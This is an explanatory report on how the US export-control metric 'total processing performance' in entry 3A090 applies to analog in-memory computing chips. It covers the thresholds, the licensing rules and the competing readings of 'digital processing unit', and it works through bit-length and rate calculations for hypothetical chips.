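# How the US "total processing performance" formula applies to analog in-memory computing chips

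## The export rule and the chips it has to rate

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main number US export rules use to sort computing chips. It combines how many multiplications a chip can perform each second with how many bits each multiplication handles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the rules, has used TPP in its present form since October 2023, mainly to limit China's access to chips that train and run large AI models.

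Analog in-memory computing chips do the same work in an unusual way. An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them in a logic circuit and writes the result back. An analog in-memory chip keeps one set of numbers in memory and does the multiplication there, by passing currents or charges through the memory cells.

The bit length in the TPP formula is hard to apply to analog in-memory computing chips. A digital multiplier has an obvious bit length because its designer gave it a fixed number of wires for each input number. In an analog array, the numbers are voltages, currents and charges, and their precision depends on the converters at the edge of the array and on electrical noise.

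### The formula

The Commerce Control List is the catalogue of goods, software and technology that BIS controls by name. Each entry has a short code, and the entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090. Its technical notes define TPP, and their wording in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) matches in substance what the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) first published:

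TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation, D = A × B + C, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers) in the manufacturer's brochure. The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication, so it is 8 if a chip multiplies an 8-bit number by a 4-bit number. The width of the running total C does not affect the bit length.

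BIS gives one worked example. A chip that performs 600 TOPS on 8-bit integers has a MacTOPS of 300, and 2 × 300 × 8 = 4800. A chip that performs 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers has a MacTOPS of 150, and 2 × 150 × 16 = 4800. The example suggests why the formula includes bit length. Digital hardware can often do about twice as many operations at half the bit length, so counting operations alone would make the 8-bit chip look twice as powerful.

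Many chips work at several precisions, and a chip's TPP is the highest value across them. For example, a hypothetical chip might offer 400 TOPS at 8 bits and 250 TFLOPS at 16 bits. Multiplying each rate by its bit length gives 3200 and 4000, so the chip's TPP is 4000. Some chips run faster by skipping zeros in a matrix, but BIS uses their slower rate for dense matrices, without skipping. The rate is always the theoretical maximum rather than the measured speed on a real program, and BIS assumes this maximum is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material.

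### The thresholds

BIS classifies chips using both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. That area counts only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, officials probably wanted to catch datacenter chips well below a TPP of 4800, since a buyer could use more of them to do the same job, but lowering the TPP threshold alone would also have caught discontinued datacenter chips and gaming cards. Performance density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is.

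| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | If the chip is not designed or marketed for datacenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | any | still in 3A090, with a license exception available |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more | outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4800 |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2400 or more, below 4800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 | outside 3A090 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 | outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4800 |

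The classification of a hypothetical datacenter chip with a TPP of 2000 depends on its applicable die area. If the area is 300 square millimetres, the chip's density is about 6.7 and it falls in 3A090.a. At 400 square millimetres, the density is 5 and the chip falls in 3A090.b. At 800, the density is 2.5 and it falls in neither paragraph.

The last column of the table comes from Note 2 to the entry, which excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4800 and is not designed or marketed for datacenters. According to CSET, BIS and compliance lawyers look at whether the chip has datacenter features, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and whether the maker's press releases and datasheets pitch it for datacenters. The exclusion could matter a great deal for analog chips, since a maker who builds for cameras, robots or laptops can ignore the density column and only has to keep TPP below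 4800.

CSET notes that TPP is calculated at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because the regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages on one board. Splitting a processor into small pieces therefore does not help an exporter. Four chips with a TPP of 1200 each, none near a threshold alone, make a board with a TPP of 4800.

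Entry 3A991.p has a much lower threshold than 3A090. It covers integrated circuits that no other entry specifies and that reach 8 TOPS or more, or that exchange data with other chips (apart from volatile memory) at 150 gigabytes per second or more. The 8 TOPS test does not depend on bit length, so operations on 4-bit and 16-bit numbers count alike. Any substantial analog chip will pass 8 TOPS, so the argument over its precision hardly matters for this entry. The consequences are also milder, because the only reason for control in 3A991 is anti-terrorism, whereas 3A090 adds regional stability, the ground on which BIS restricts sales to China.

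A note to 3A090 lists in-memory processors among the chip types the entry includes. The entry itself, however, covers chips "having one or more digital processing units", and whether an analog array counts as a digital processing unit is a separate legal question.

### What a classification leads to

An exporter needs a license to send a chip listed in 3A090 to certain destinations and customers, but the listing does not itself ban the export. BIS has changed which destinations and customers require a license several times.

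In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The February 2025 text of 3A090 still shows the worldwide requirement, so that row of its license table is out of date. The November rule seems to have left the TPP formula unchanged. BIS's summary of it describes changes to destinations, datacenter use and the checks that chip factories must make, but no changes to TPP or the thresholds. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists no changes to either.

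As of December 2026, an exporter of advanced computing chips needs a license to ship to three overlapping groups of countries: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rules treat Macau as part of D:5. The 2023 version left out countries that were also in the friendly groups A:5 or A:6, in practice Israel and Cyprus. The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts shipments there to companies with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter reports them. The exporter also needs a license for any destination if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

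The 2025 text of 3A090 offers a license exception for datacenter chips in 3A090.b and for non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4800 or more. Under the 2023 version, as CSET described it, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping such a chip to Macau or a D:5 country, and needed no license for other destinations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reviewed full license applications for China itself under a presumption of denial until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which it can exchange data with its main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to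 end users in China or Macau, and re-exports from third countries still face the presumption of denial.

According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant must show that the exports will not delay US customers' orders, and that the total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers. The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. Before each shipment, a testing laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must confirm the chip's specifications.

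TPP is one of the specifications that the laboratory must confirm. The laboratory can check a digital chip's rate and read off its word length, but it would have to decide what an analog chip's word length is before it could certify anything. The bandwidth limit may rarely restrict a chip that keeps most of its weights inside its own arrays, since such a chip needs little traffic to outside memory.

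The November rule also applies TPP to whole datacenters. It requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a datacenter that provides more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Earlier rules had allowed such access. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. The 12,000,000 limit equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4800 each. If those chips were analog and BIS decided that their bit length was half of what the maker had assumed, the datacenter could offer 5,000 of them within the same limit.

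Foundries also have reason to want a definite TPP figure, because BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip from a foundry (roughly, one made at the 16/14 nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors) falls under 3A090.a and is meant for datacenters. Under the 2025 text, the foundry can overcome this presumption with a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized, or by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries. A designer of analog chips who relies on the datasheet route has to state a bit length in writing and be able to defend it.

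### How an analog array multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. The vector holds the inputs to a layer, and the matrix holds the layer's weights, which are fixed by training. Multiplying a vector by an N × N matrix takes N² multiply-accumulates, or 2N² operations by the datasheet convention. On a conventional processor, much of the energy goes into moving the weights to the multiplier. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory* (Haensch, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) puts the energy of one access to off-chip DRAM at roughly a hundred times that of an access to on-chip memory.

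A crossbar array avoids most of that movement. It is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores one weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. These currents add up on the column wire, according to Kirchhoff's current law, which gives the sum of the products.

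In an example grid of two rows and two columns, 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and a conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1. A current of 1 microampere therefore represents a product of 1. The inputs are 2 and 1, so the top row carries 0.2 volts and the bottom row 0.1 volts. The weights are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
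| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 20 µS gives 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 40 µS gives 4 µA |
| Current at the foot of the column | 5 µA | 8 µA |

The answer is (5, 8), which matches 2×1 + 1×3 and 2×2 + 1×4 worked by hand. The grid has done four multiply-accumulates, or eight operations, in a single step. The attraction is that a larger grid does more operations in the same time. Haensch and colleagues note that an N×N array performs all 2N² operations within one fixed integration time, the period over which the circuit collects current from the columns. With 256 rows and 256 columns, that is 131,072 operations at once.

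The rest of the chip is digital, so the array needs converters at its inputs and outputs. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns the input number into a voltage or, in some designs, a pulse whose length represents the value. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the bottom of the columns turns the current or charge back into a number. Several columns often take turns on one ADC because ADCs use a lot of area and power.

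The small grid shows how an ADC can change the result. A 3-bit ADC has eight output codes. With steps of 1 microampere, it can output whole numbers from 0 to 7, so it reads column 1 correctly as 5. Column 2 carries 8 microamperes, which is above the ADC's range, so it outputs 7. A 4-bit ADC with the same steps reads both columns correctly. Noise can also cause errors. If it raises the current in column 1 from 5 to 5.3 microamperes, the ADC still rounds to 5. At 5.6 it rounds to 6, and the answer is wrong even though every digital part of the chip has worked correctly.

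### What the cells are made of

The grid works with any device that can hold a conductance or an equivalent. Haensch and colleagues separate designs that store weights digitally, as one or a few bits per cell, from designs whose cells can take any value between low and high conductance. Both kinds compute in analog. Four types of cell matter most for the chips that companies have built or proposed.

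Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, stores charge on an isolated piece of each transistor. Careful programming can set the charge to one of many levels, which determines how readily the transistor conducts. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. A heating pulse changes how much of the material is crystalline, which changes its conductance. In resistive memory, a voltage grows or dissolves a thin conducting path through an insulator. All three keep their contents when the power is off, which suits a neural network whose weights seldom change.

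The fourth type starts from SRAM, the fast memory used in processors. An SRAM cell holds only a 0 or 1 and has no useful range of conductances, so designers add a small capacitor to it. The cell multiplies its stored bit by an input bit and charges the capacitor if the product is 1. The circuit then connects the capacitors in a column, and their charge evens out. If three capacitors in a column of four were charged, the column settles at three quarters of the full voltage, and an ADC reads that voltage as a count of 3. A weight of several bits needs several columns, with digital logic to combine their results. Among developers of analog in-memory chips, Mythic has built on flash, IBM on phase-change memory, and EnCharge on capacitors.

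In a digital multiplier, a number has eight bits because eight wires carry it. A phase-change cell stores a weight as the conductance of a piece of material, which might be 30.4 microsiemens when the designer wanted 30. The number of bits this is equivalent to depends on how precisely the conductance can be set and read.

The choice of bit length can move a chip from below the rule's lowest TPP threshold to its highest. A hypothetical datacenter chip with a peak rate of 400 TOPS has a TPP of 1200 at a bit length of 3, which puts it outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. At 4 bits its TPP is 1600, where its performance density begins to matter. At 8 bits its TPP is 3200, and at 12 bits it is 4800, which places the chip in 3A090.a whatever its density.

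Even the grid of two rows and two columns offers several candidates for the bit length. Its inputs fit in 2 bits, and its weights, which run up to 4, need 3. The ADC needs 4 bits to read the two results, and would need 6 to cover every sum that inputs and weights of those sizes could produce. If the noise is bad enough, the true precision of the output is lower than the ADC's nominal resolution. BIS's definition points to the inputs of the multiplication, but the array physically multiplies a voltage by a conductance, so it isn't obvious which number to use.

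## Whether an analog array counts as a "digital processing unit"

The bit length of an analog array matters only if 3A090 covers the array. The entry applies to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units", but BIS has not defined that term. Exporters did not face this problem under the first version of the entry, because it had a separate clause for analog hardware.

### The analog clause of 2022

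The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created 3A090 in October 2022 with four paragraphs. Each compared a chip's score with a threshold of 4800, but the calculation depended on the hardware.

| Paragraph | Hardware | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | Digital processors that execute machine instructions | TOPS × bit length |
| a.2 | Other digital computational units | TOPS × bit length |
| a.3 | "Analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computational units | TOPS × 8 |
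| a.4 | Any combination of these | Sum of the scores |

Because a.3 fixed the multiplier at 8, exporters did not have to determine how precise an analog array was. An analog chip reached the threshold of 4800 at 600 TOPS whether its results were accurate to 4 bits or to 10. For digital hardware, exporters had to use the actual bit length, which at that time meant the widest input or output of the operation. Paragraph a.4 covered chips with both digital and analog parts. A chip with a digital score of 3000 and analog arrays running at 250 TOPS had a total of 3000 + 250 × 8 = 5000, which was above the threshold although neither part reached it alone.

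All four paragraphs applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but not transfers to or from volatile memory such as DRAM. Chips in large training clusters need fast links because they constantly pass intermediate results to one another. An analog in-memory chip for a camera or a laptop doesn't need them, because its weights stay in its arrays and the data moving on and off the chip is mostly inputs and results. BIS's clause for analog hardware therefore probably caught few analog chips, if any.

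BIS also had to define an operation for hardware that does not execute instructions, so it introduced the "primitive computational unit", which has zero or more modifiable weights, one or more inputs and one or more outputs. BIS's examples included artificial neurons, multiply-accumulate units, analog multipliers and processing units that use memristors (devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them). They also included processing units with "analog or multi-level nonvolatile weights", a description that fits flash and phase-change arrays. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each modifiable weight counted as an input.

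A column in an array with 256 rows has 256 inputs and 256 weights. If the column counts as one unit, N is 512, because BIS treated the weights as further inputs, and the column performs 2 × 512 − 1 = 1,023 operations in a single step. The usual convention of two operations per multiply-accumulate gives 512, about half as many. The formula looks sensible if N is 256, because multiplying 256 pairs of numbers and adding the products takes 256 multiplications and 255 additions, which is 2N − 1.

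The total depends on where one unit ends and the next begins, which BIS did not specify. If each cell is a unit, it has one input and one weight, so N is 2, the cell performs 3 operations and the column performs 768. The current already on the column wire could also count as an input, since the cell adds its own current to it. N would then be 3, and the cell would perform 5 operations and the column 1,280. The table below applies these counts to a hypothetical analog chip that its maker rates at 320 TOPS in the usual way.

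| What counts as a unit | Operations per column | Rate (TOPS) | Score (rate × 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual convention, for comparison | 512 | 320 | 2560 |
| A cell with its input and weight | 768 | 480 | 3840 |
| A whole column | 1,023 | 639 | 5115 |
| A cell with its input, weight and running total | 1,280 | 800 | 6400 |

The same chip's TPP can be above or below 4800. Treating the whole array as one unit gives an even stranger result, because BIS counted every weight "contained in the processing element" as an input. A 256 × 256 array has 65,536 weights and 256 inputs, so N is 65,792, and each column's output would count as 131,583 operations. That is about 257 times the usual figure, and BIS can hardly have intended it.

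BIS took a chip's rate from its manufacturer's published claims, as it does under the current rule. An exporter of the 320 TOPS chip could therefore have used the datasheet to calculate 2560, while an official applying the 2N − 1 count to whole columns would have calculated 5115.

### The October 2023 rewrite

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced all four paragraphs with the present entry. This removed the clause specific to analog chips, along with the fixed 8, the 2N − 1 count and the list with memristors. But it also removed the 600 gigabytes per second test, so slow links to other chips no longer kept analog chips out of 3A090.

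BIS presented the rewrite as a simplification. It had received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and several people had complained about the arithmetic. One commenter pointed out that BIS had not defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that TOPS was ambiguous. Another commenter worried that the reference to bit-manipulation and bitwise operations could cover any kind of data processing, including a network router's. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. Another comment was about programmable chips, which cannot calculate anything until someone configures them. BIS considered writing a practical guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee but decided that a simpler calculation would be better.

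BIS did not mention analog chips in its answers to the comments on 3A090 or in its description of the new entry, and it gave no separate reason for deleting a.3. Its stated aim for the entry as a whole was to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but could still train advanced AI models with military uses. Since BIS wanted to widen the control, it had little reason to release a class of AI hardware from it, though it may not have thought about analog chips.

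According to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, BIS probably did not intend the entry to restrict general-purpose processors (CPUs), but some now need export licenses because designers have been adding specialized units for AI calculations. An exporter of analog chips therefore has to work from the entry's wording rather than from what BIS probably intended.

### Three readings of the current entry

The wording allows at least three readings:

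- **Digital-only reading:** the exporter counts only the digital processing units, and analog arrays add nothing to the chip's TPP.
- **Whole-chip reading:** a single digital processing unit brings the chip into the entry, and the exporter then adds up all the processing units, including the analog ones.
- **Interface reading:** an array that takes in digital numbers and puts out digital numbers is itself a digital processing unit, whatever happens inside it.

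Two hypothetical datacenter chips show the difference. Each chip's analog arrays run at 500 TOPS, which would give them a TPP of 4000 if their bit length were 8. Chip A also has digital processing units with a TPP of 900. Besides its arrays, Chip B has only converters and control circuits. The table is based on the assumption that these are not processing units.

| Reading | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
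| Digital-only | TPP of 900, outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| Whole-chip | TPP of 4900, in 3A090.a | Outside 3A090 |
| Interface | TPP of 4900, in 3A090.a | TPP of 4000, so performance density decides |

The best argument for the digital-only reading is the word "digital" in 3A090. In the same 2023 rule, BIS revised 3A991.p, the entry with the 8 TOPS threshold, which applies to integrated circuits without requiring a digital processing unit, so the word presumably has some purpose in 3A090. The grammar also supports this reading. 3A090 covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", and the second "having" most naturally refers to the units, the nearest noun. On that view, the digital units themselves must reach the TPP threshold.

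The definition of TPP points towards the whole-chip reading. TPP is a total over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". BIS had also used the term "processing units" for analog hardware in its 2022 examples of memristors and analog weights. Under the digital-only reading, the term could be shorthand for the digital processing units in the entry. The whole-chip reading does not need this assumption, and it produces the same kind of total as the old a.4, which added analog and digital scores.

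The whole-chip reading still requires deciding which digital circuits are processing units. This is easy for the chip that *DARTH-PUM* (2026) proposes, which combines analog and digital in-memory computing to avoid sending data to an outside processor or relying on circuits built for one application. The digital part processes data in any ordinary sense, so on the whole-chip reading the exporter would have to count the analog part too.

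Many other analog chips have only small digital circuits around their arrays, such as adders for partial results. If such an adder is a digital processing unit, the whole-chip reading covers nearly every analog chip. If a processing unit must perform multiply-accumulates, a designer might keep a chip out of 3A090 by leaving out digital multipliers. The TPP formula measures only multiply-accumulates, which supports this narrower definition, but the text of the entry does not require that definition. Either way, whether a very large analog array counts could depend on a small block of logic, which seems arbitrary.

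The interface reading avoids that problem. It also has some support in the definition of bit length, which assumes that the inputs to a multiplication have a length in bits. An array with 8-bit converters on its rows receives 8-bit numbers, at least at its edge. Digital circuits also operate with voltages and currents, and engineers call them digital because one range of voltages represents a 0 and another represents a 1.

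It can be hard to tell whether a chip that mixes digital and analog parts counts as a "digital processing unit". TrendForce (2026) describes one such chip, which a research team built to solve systems of equations. It has two arrays of 64 × 64 cells, and each cell combines SRAM, a digital memory, with resistors that can be set to several levels. The chip also contains operational amplifiers and analog-to-digital converters. The cells hold digital bits and the converters produce digital results, but the calculation between them is analog.

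The main objection to the interface reading is that BIS treated digital and analog units as different categories in the 2022 rule. Analog arrays on computing chips normally have converters, so if converters were enough to make an array digital, a.3 would have covered almost nothing. BIS could have changed what it meant by "digital" in 2023, but it did not indicate this when it explained the rewrite. The Commerce Control List also has a separate term, "hybrid computers," for equipment that mixes the two. Entry 4A994 covers hybrid computers with certain analog-to-digital converters in one paragraph and "digital computers" in another.

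### Weighing the remaining evidence

The list of chip types in 3A090 includes in-memory processors, but this is not strong evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to control analog arrays. BIS wrote the list in 2022, when a.3 expressly covered analog hardware, then carried it over in 2023 and kept it again in February 2025. The term "in-memory processors" also fits digital designs, such as the digital half of *DARTH-PUM*, so the list makes sense even if analog arrays are outside the entry. The list gives examples of circuits "specified by 3A090", so a chip of a listed type must still meet the entry's other conditions, including the one about digital processing units.

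A note to 4A090 is weaker evidence. That entry covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip, and in the 2023 text the note extends "computers" to digital, hybrid and analog computers. An analog computer can contain a digital chip, so the note does not show that an analog chip can be in 3A090. The note dates from 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) amended it in April 2024 to clarify the use of the term "computers" and did not mention analog hardware when explaining the change.

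The deletion of a.3 is harder to assess, because removing a paragraph does not necessarily end control of the hardware it covered. BIS also deleted a.2, which covered digital accelerators that do not execute machine instructions. Those chips are surely still in 3A090, because they are digital processing units in any ordinary sense. The case that analog arrays are still controlled is weaker, since the new wording does not obviously include them.

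Small differences in wording are also limited evidence of what BIS meant, because the 2023 rule contains several mistakes. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the data transfer test in the revised 3A090, but the published entry has no such test. In April 2024 BIS removed references to a Note 4 that it had dropped while drafting the rule, and filled in a paragraph of 4A090 that it had accidentally left blank. The missing "digital" in the definition of TPP could be another mistake.

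The whole-chip reading seems the best fit for a chip that has both analog arrays and digital processing units. It accounts for both "digital processing units" in the entry and "all processing units" in the definition, and it is consistent with BIS's aim of widening the control. A chip with no digital processing unit seems to fall outside 3A090, based on the wording. BIS has not defined "digital processing unit" and could reject either conclusion.

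A chip outside 3A090 can still fall under other entries. Most large analog chips would be in 3A991.p. A less obvious possibility is 4A004, which covers "neural computers" and components specially designed for them. BIS defines a neural computer as a device whose hardware can adjust the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data". An analog chip that trains a network in its own arrays might meet this definition, but one that only runs a network trained elsewhere probably would not. Classification under 4A004 could matter to an exporter because BIS controls that entry for national security as well as anti-terrorism reasons.

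### How an exporter can get an answer

Some exporters will not need to settle the question. An exporter can calculate TPP with the analog arrays included, at the longest bit length BIS might plausibly choose. The chip is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b on all three readings if the result is below 1600, or below 4800 for a chip not designed or marketed for datacenters.

Exporters normally classify their own products, but they can ask BIS to classify a particular product or to give an advisory opinion on how it interprets a rule. A company with a finished analog chip would probably prefer a classification, since it would apply directly to that chip. It would make sense for the request to describe the converters, the arrays and every digital circuit that processes data, because the three readings depend on these details. An advisory opinion would be more useful to a company that is still deciding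 how much digital logic to put beside its arrays.

BIS does not appear to have published a classification, advisory opinion or FAQ answer on whether an analog array is a digital processing unit. It makes some advisory opinions public, but classifications are less visible. BIS said in 2023 that a statute generally requires it to withhold certain information, partly to protect confidential business information, so it may have classified an analog chip without the public learning of it. BIS's summary of the comments on 3A090 includes none about analog hardware, so analog chip makers seem not to have raised the question in 2022 and 2023.

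Since April 2024, an exporter who uses the notification procedure for less sensitive 3A090 chips has had to give BIS the chip's TPP, its performance density and a datasheet or similar document that shows what the chip is for and how the company markets it. BIS does not require a classification beforehand but has said one would help, because its staff would already know the chip's performance. The procedure is of little use to an exporter who thinks the chip is outside 3A090, since filing a notification means treating the chip as covered.

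Chip designers can also use the advisory opinion process to ask BIS to add them to its list of approved designers, whose TPP statements a foundry can rely on. However, approval applies to the company and does not determine whether its stated TPP should include analog arrays.

A company that wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to change the text can comment on the November 2026 rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS asked for comments on that rule's revisions and additions, which may not include the meaning of "digital processing unit." But BIS was flexible in 2023, when it answered a request for the policy reasons behind older controls even though it considered the request somewhat outside the scope of the rule at issue. An analog chip maker could also argue that the question now matters to datacenter operators, who have to work out whether the TPP they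 provide to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country exceeds the limit of 12,000,000.

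## Counting operations and choosing the input bit length

An exporter who decides that an analog array counts towards TPP must work out how many multiply-accumulates the array performs each second and what bit length to assign them. The exporter can find the rate by counting cells and timing the array, but choosing the bit length takes more judgment. In some designs, the way the exporter counts operations can change the TPP by a factor of eight.

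### Deriving the rate

Each cell in a crossbar array performs one multiply-accumulate per matrix-vector product, with its input as A, its weight as B and the current already on the column wire as C. An array therefore performs as many multiply-accumulates per product as it has cells. For a chip with identical arrays:

MacTOPS = arrays × rows × columns ÷ (time per matrix-vector product in seconds × 10¹²)

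The formula for a digital chip's rate has the same structure. Qualcomm (2024) calculates TOPS as 2 × the number of multiply-accumulate units × their clock frequency, divided by one trillion. In an analog chip, the cells replace the multiply-accumulate units, and the number of products per second replaces the clock frequency.

A hypothetical reference chip has 64 arrays with 256 rows and 256 columns each. Every row takes an 8-bit input and every cell holds an 8-bit weight. Each array completes a matrix-vector product every 100 nanoseconds.

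| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 64 × 256 × 256 | 4,194,304 |
| MacTOPS | 4,194,304 ÷ 100 nanoseconds, in trillions per second | 41.94 |
| TOPS | 2 × 41.94 | 83.9 |
| TPP at a bit length of 8 | 83.9 × 8 | 671 |

The reference chip's TPP of 671 is far below 1600, so the chip falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A board would need eight of these chips to pass 4800. A digital chip running at 1 gigahertz would need about 42,000 multiply-accumulate units to match the reference chip's rate. The analog chip has a hundred times as many cells, but each cell operates only ten million times a second.

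### What limits the time per product

The time per product covers applying the inputs, letting the voltages and currents settle, collecting the current or charge, and converting the results.

In designs that represent an input by the length of a pulse, more precise inputs take longer. An 8-bit input needs a pulse of up to 255 clock ticks, and a 4-bit input needs one of up to 15. With ticks of 0.2 nanoseconds, the longest pulse lasts 51 nanoseconds at 8 bits and 3 nanoseconds at 4 bits.

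The ADCs can take even longer if several columns share each one. Haensch and colleagues describe this sharing as a significant source of delay. The table below shows its effect on the reference chip, assuming that the inputs and the array take 20 nanoseconds and each conversion takes 10.

| Columns per ADC | Time for all conversions | Time per product | TOPS | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
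| 1 | 10 ns | 30 ns | 280 | 2,237 |
| 8 | 80 ns | 100 ns | 83.9 | 671 |
| 32 | 320 ns | 340 ns | 24.7 | 197 |

The arrays are the same in all three rows, but the TPP ranges from 197 to 2,237 depending on the number of ADCs. Conversion time seems to belong in the calculation, because BIS defines the computation as D = A × B + C, and the chip has no usable D until an ADC has read the column. If the theoretical peak included only the 20 nanoseconds in which the cells multiply, the chip's TPP would be 3,355.

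The relevant time is the interval between one product and the next, which can be shorter than the time a single product takes from start to finish. Some chips have circuits that hold the column results while the ADCs convert them, so the array can start on its next inputs. With these circuits and eight columns per ADC, the reference chip could finish a product every 80 nanoseconds, and its TPP would rise to 839.

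### What the theoretical peak leaves out

To calculate the peak, the exporter assumes that every array is always busy with a matrix that fills it. Real networks rarely achieve this. A layer with a 100 × 100 matrix uses about 15 percent of the cells in one of the reference chip's arrays, but the multiplication still takes 100 nanoseconds.

Arrays also sit idle while others finish. In a convolutional network, a common type for image recognition, a layer applies the same weights to many patches of an image, and early layers often have more patches to process. Suppose one array holds the first layer and runs 100 times per image, while another holds the second layer and runs 10 times. The two arrays could complete 200 products in the time the first layer needs, but they complete only 110, or 55 percent of the peak.

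Haensch and colleagues give two upper limits on speed. The looser limit is twice the total number of weights divided by the integration time, which is the calculation above with the integration time as the time per product. The tighter limit also accounts for how often the busiest layer reuses its weights. Only the looser limit suits TPP, because the tighter one depends on the network that the customer runs.

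The peak also excludes the time it takes to write new weights, which can be long because programming several bits into a cell takes repeated rounds of writing and checking. If a network is too large for the reference chip, the chip might spend 1 millisecond loading weights, use them for 1,000 products in 0.1 milliseconds, and then load the next set. It would compute for about 9 percent of the time and average 7.6 TOPS, but its TPP would still be 671. BIS also rates digital chips by their peak, even though they fall short of it when they wait for data.

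The peak is less clear if a chip's arrays cannot all run at once. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the maximum rate as the one "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously". In 2023 it dropped those words and kept only the maximum "theoretically possible". If the reference chip had enough converters for only half its arrays at a time, its theoretical maximum would presumably be 41.9 TOPS. If all the arrays could run at once but the maker's software used only half of them to prevent overheating, 83.9 TOPS would be the safer figure.

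### From inputs and outputs to inputs only

Each cell in an array multiplies the number that arrives on its row (the activation) by the weight it holds. Under the current rule, the bit length is that of the wider of these two inputs. The 2022 rule also counted the output.

Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) call the switch to inputs a "quick revision" in *Back to Bits* and place it in a series of changes to US computing metrics since 1991. They argue that these changes reflect how hard it is to measure computing performance without a principled foundation.

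BIS does not appear to have explained why it dropped outputs. It may have done so because digital chips usually store the running total in many more bits than the inputs. Chips that multiply 8-bit integers, for example, commonly add up the products in 32 bits. Read literally, the 2022 wording could have given such a chip a score of 600 × 32 = 19,200 at 600 TOPS, whereas BIS's example for 8-bit integers gave 4,800.

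The same rewrite removed the fixed multiplier of 8 for analog arrays. If BIS had kept outputs in the definition, the ADC's resolution would then have affected the calculation for analog chips. The table shows what the reference chip's TPP would have been in that case.

| What counts as the output | Bits | TPP if outputs counted | TPP under the current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from an 8-bit ADC | 8 | 671 | 671 |
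| Reading from a 12-bit ADC | 12 | 1,007 | 671 |
| Exact sum of 256 products | 24 | 2,013 | 671 |

The last row needs 24 bits because the largest possible sum is 256 × 255 × 255, or about 16.6 million. Under the current rule, a better ADC changes TPP only if it changes the time per product. ADC resolution and noise affect the accuracy of the results, but BIS's definition of bit length includes neither.

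### The bit length of an activation

The activation is usually the easier input to measure because it reaches the array as a digital number. An 8-bit DAC can produce 256 different voltages, and an 8-bit pulse generator can produce 256 different pulse lengths, including zero, so 8 is the obvious bit length in both cases.

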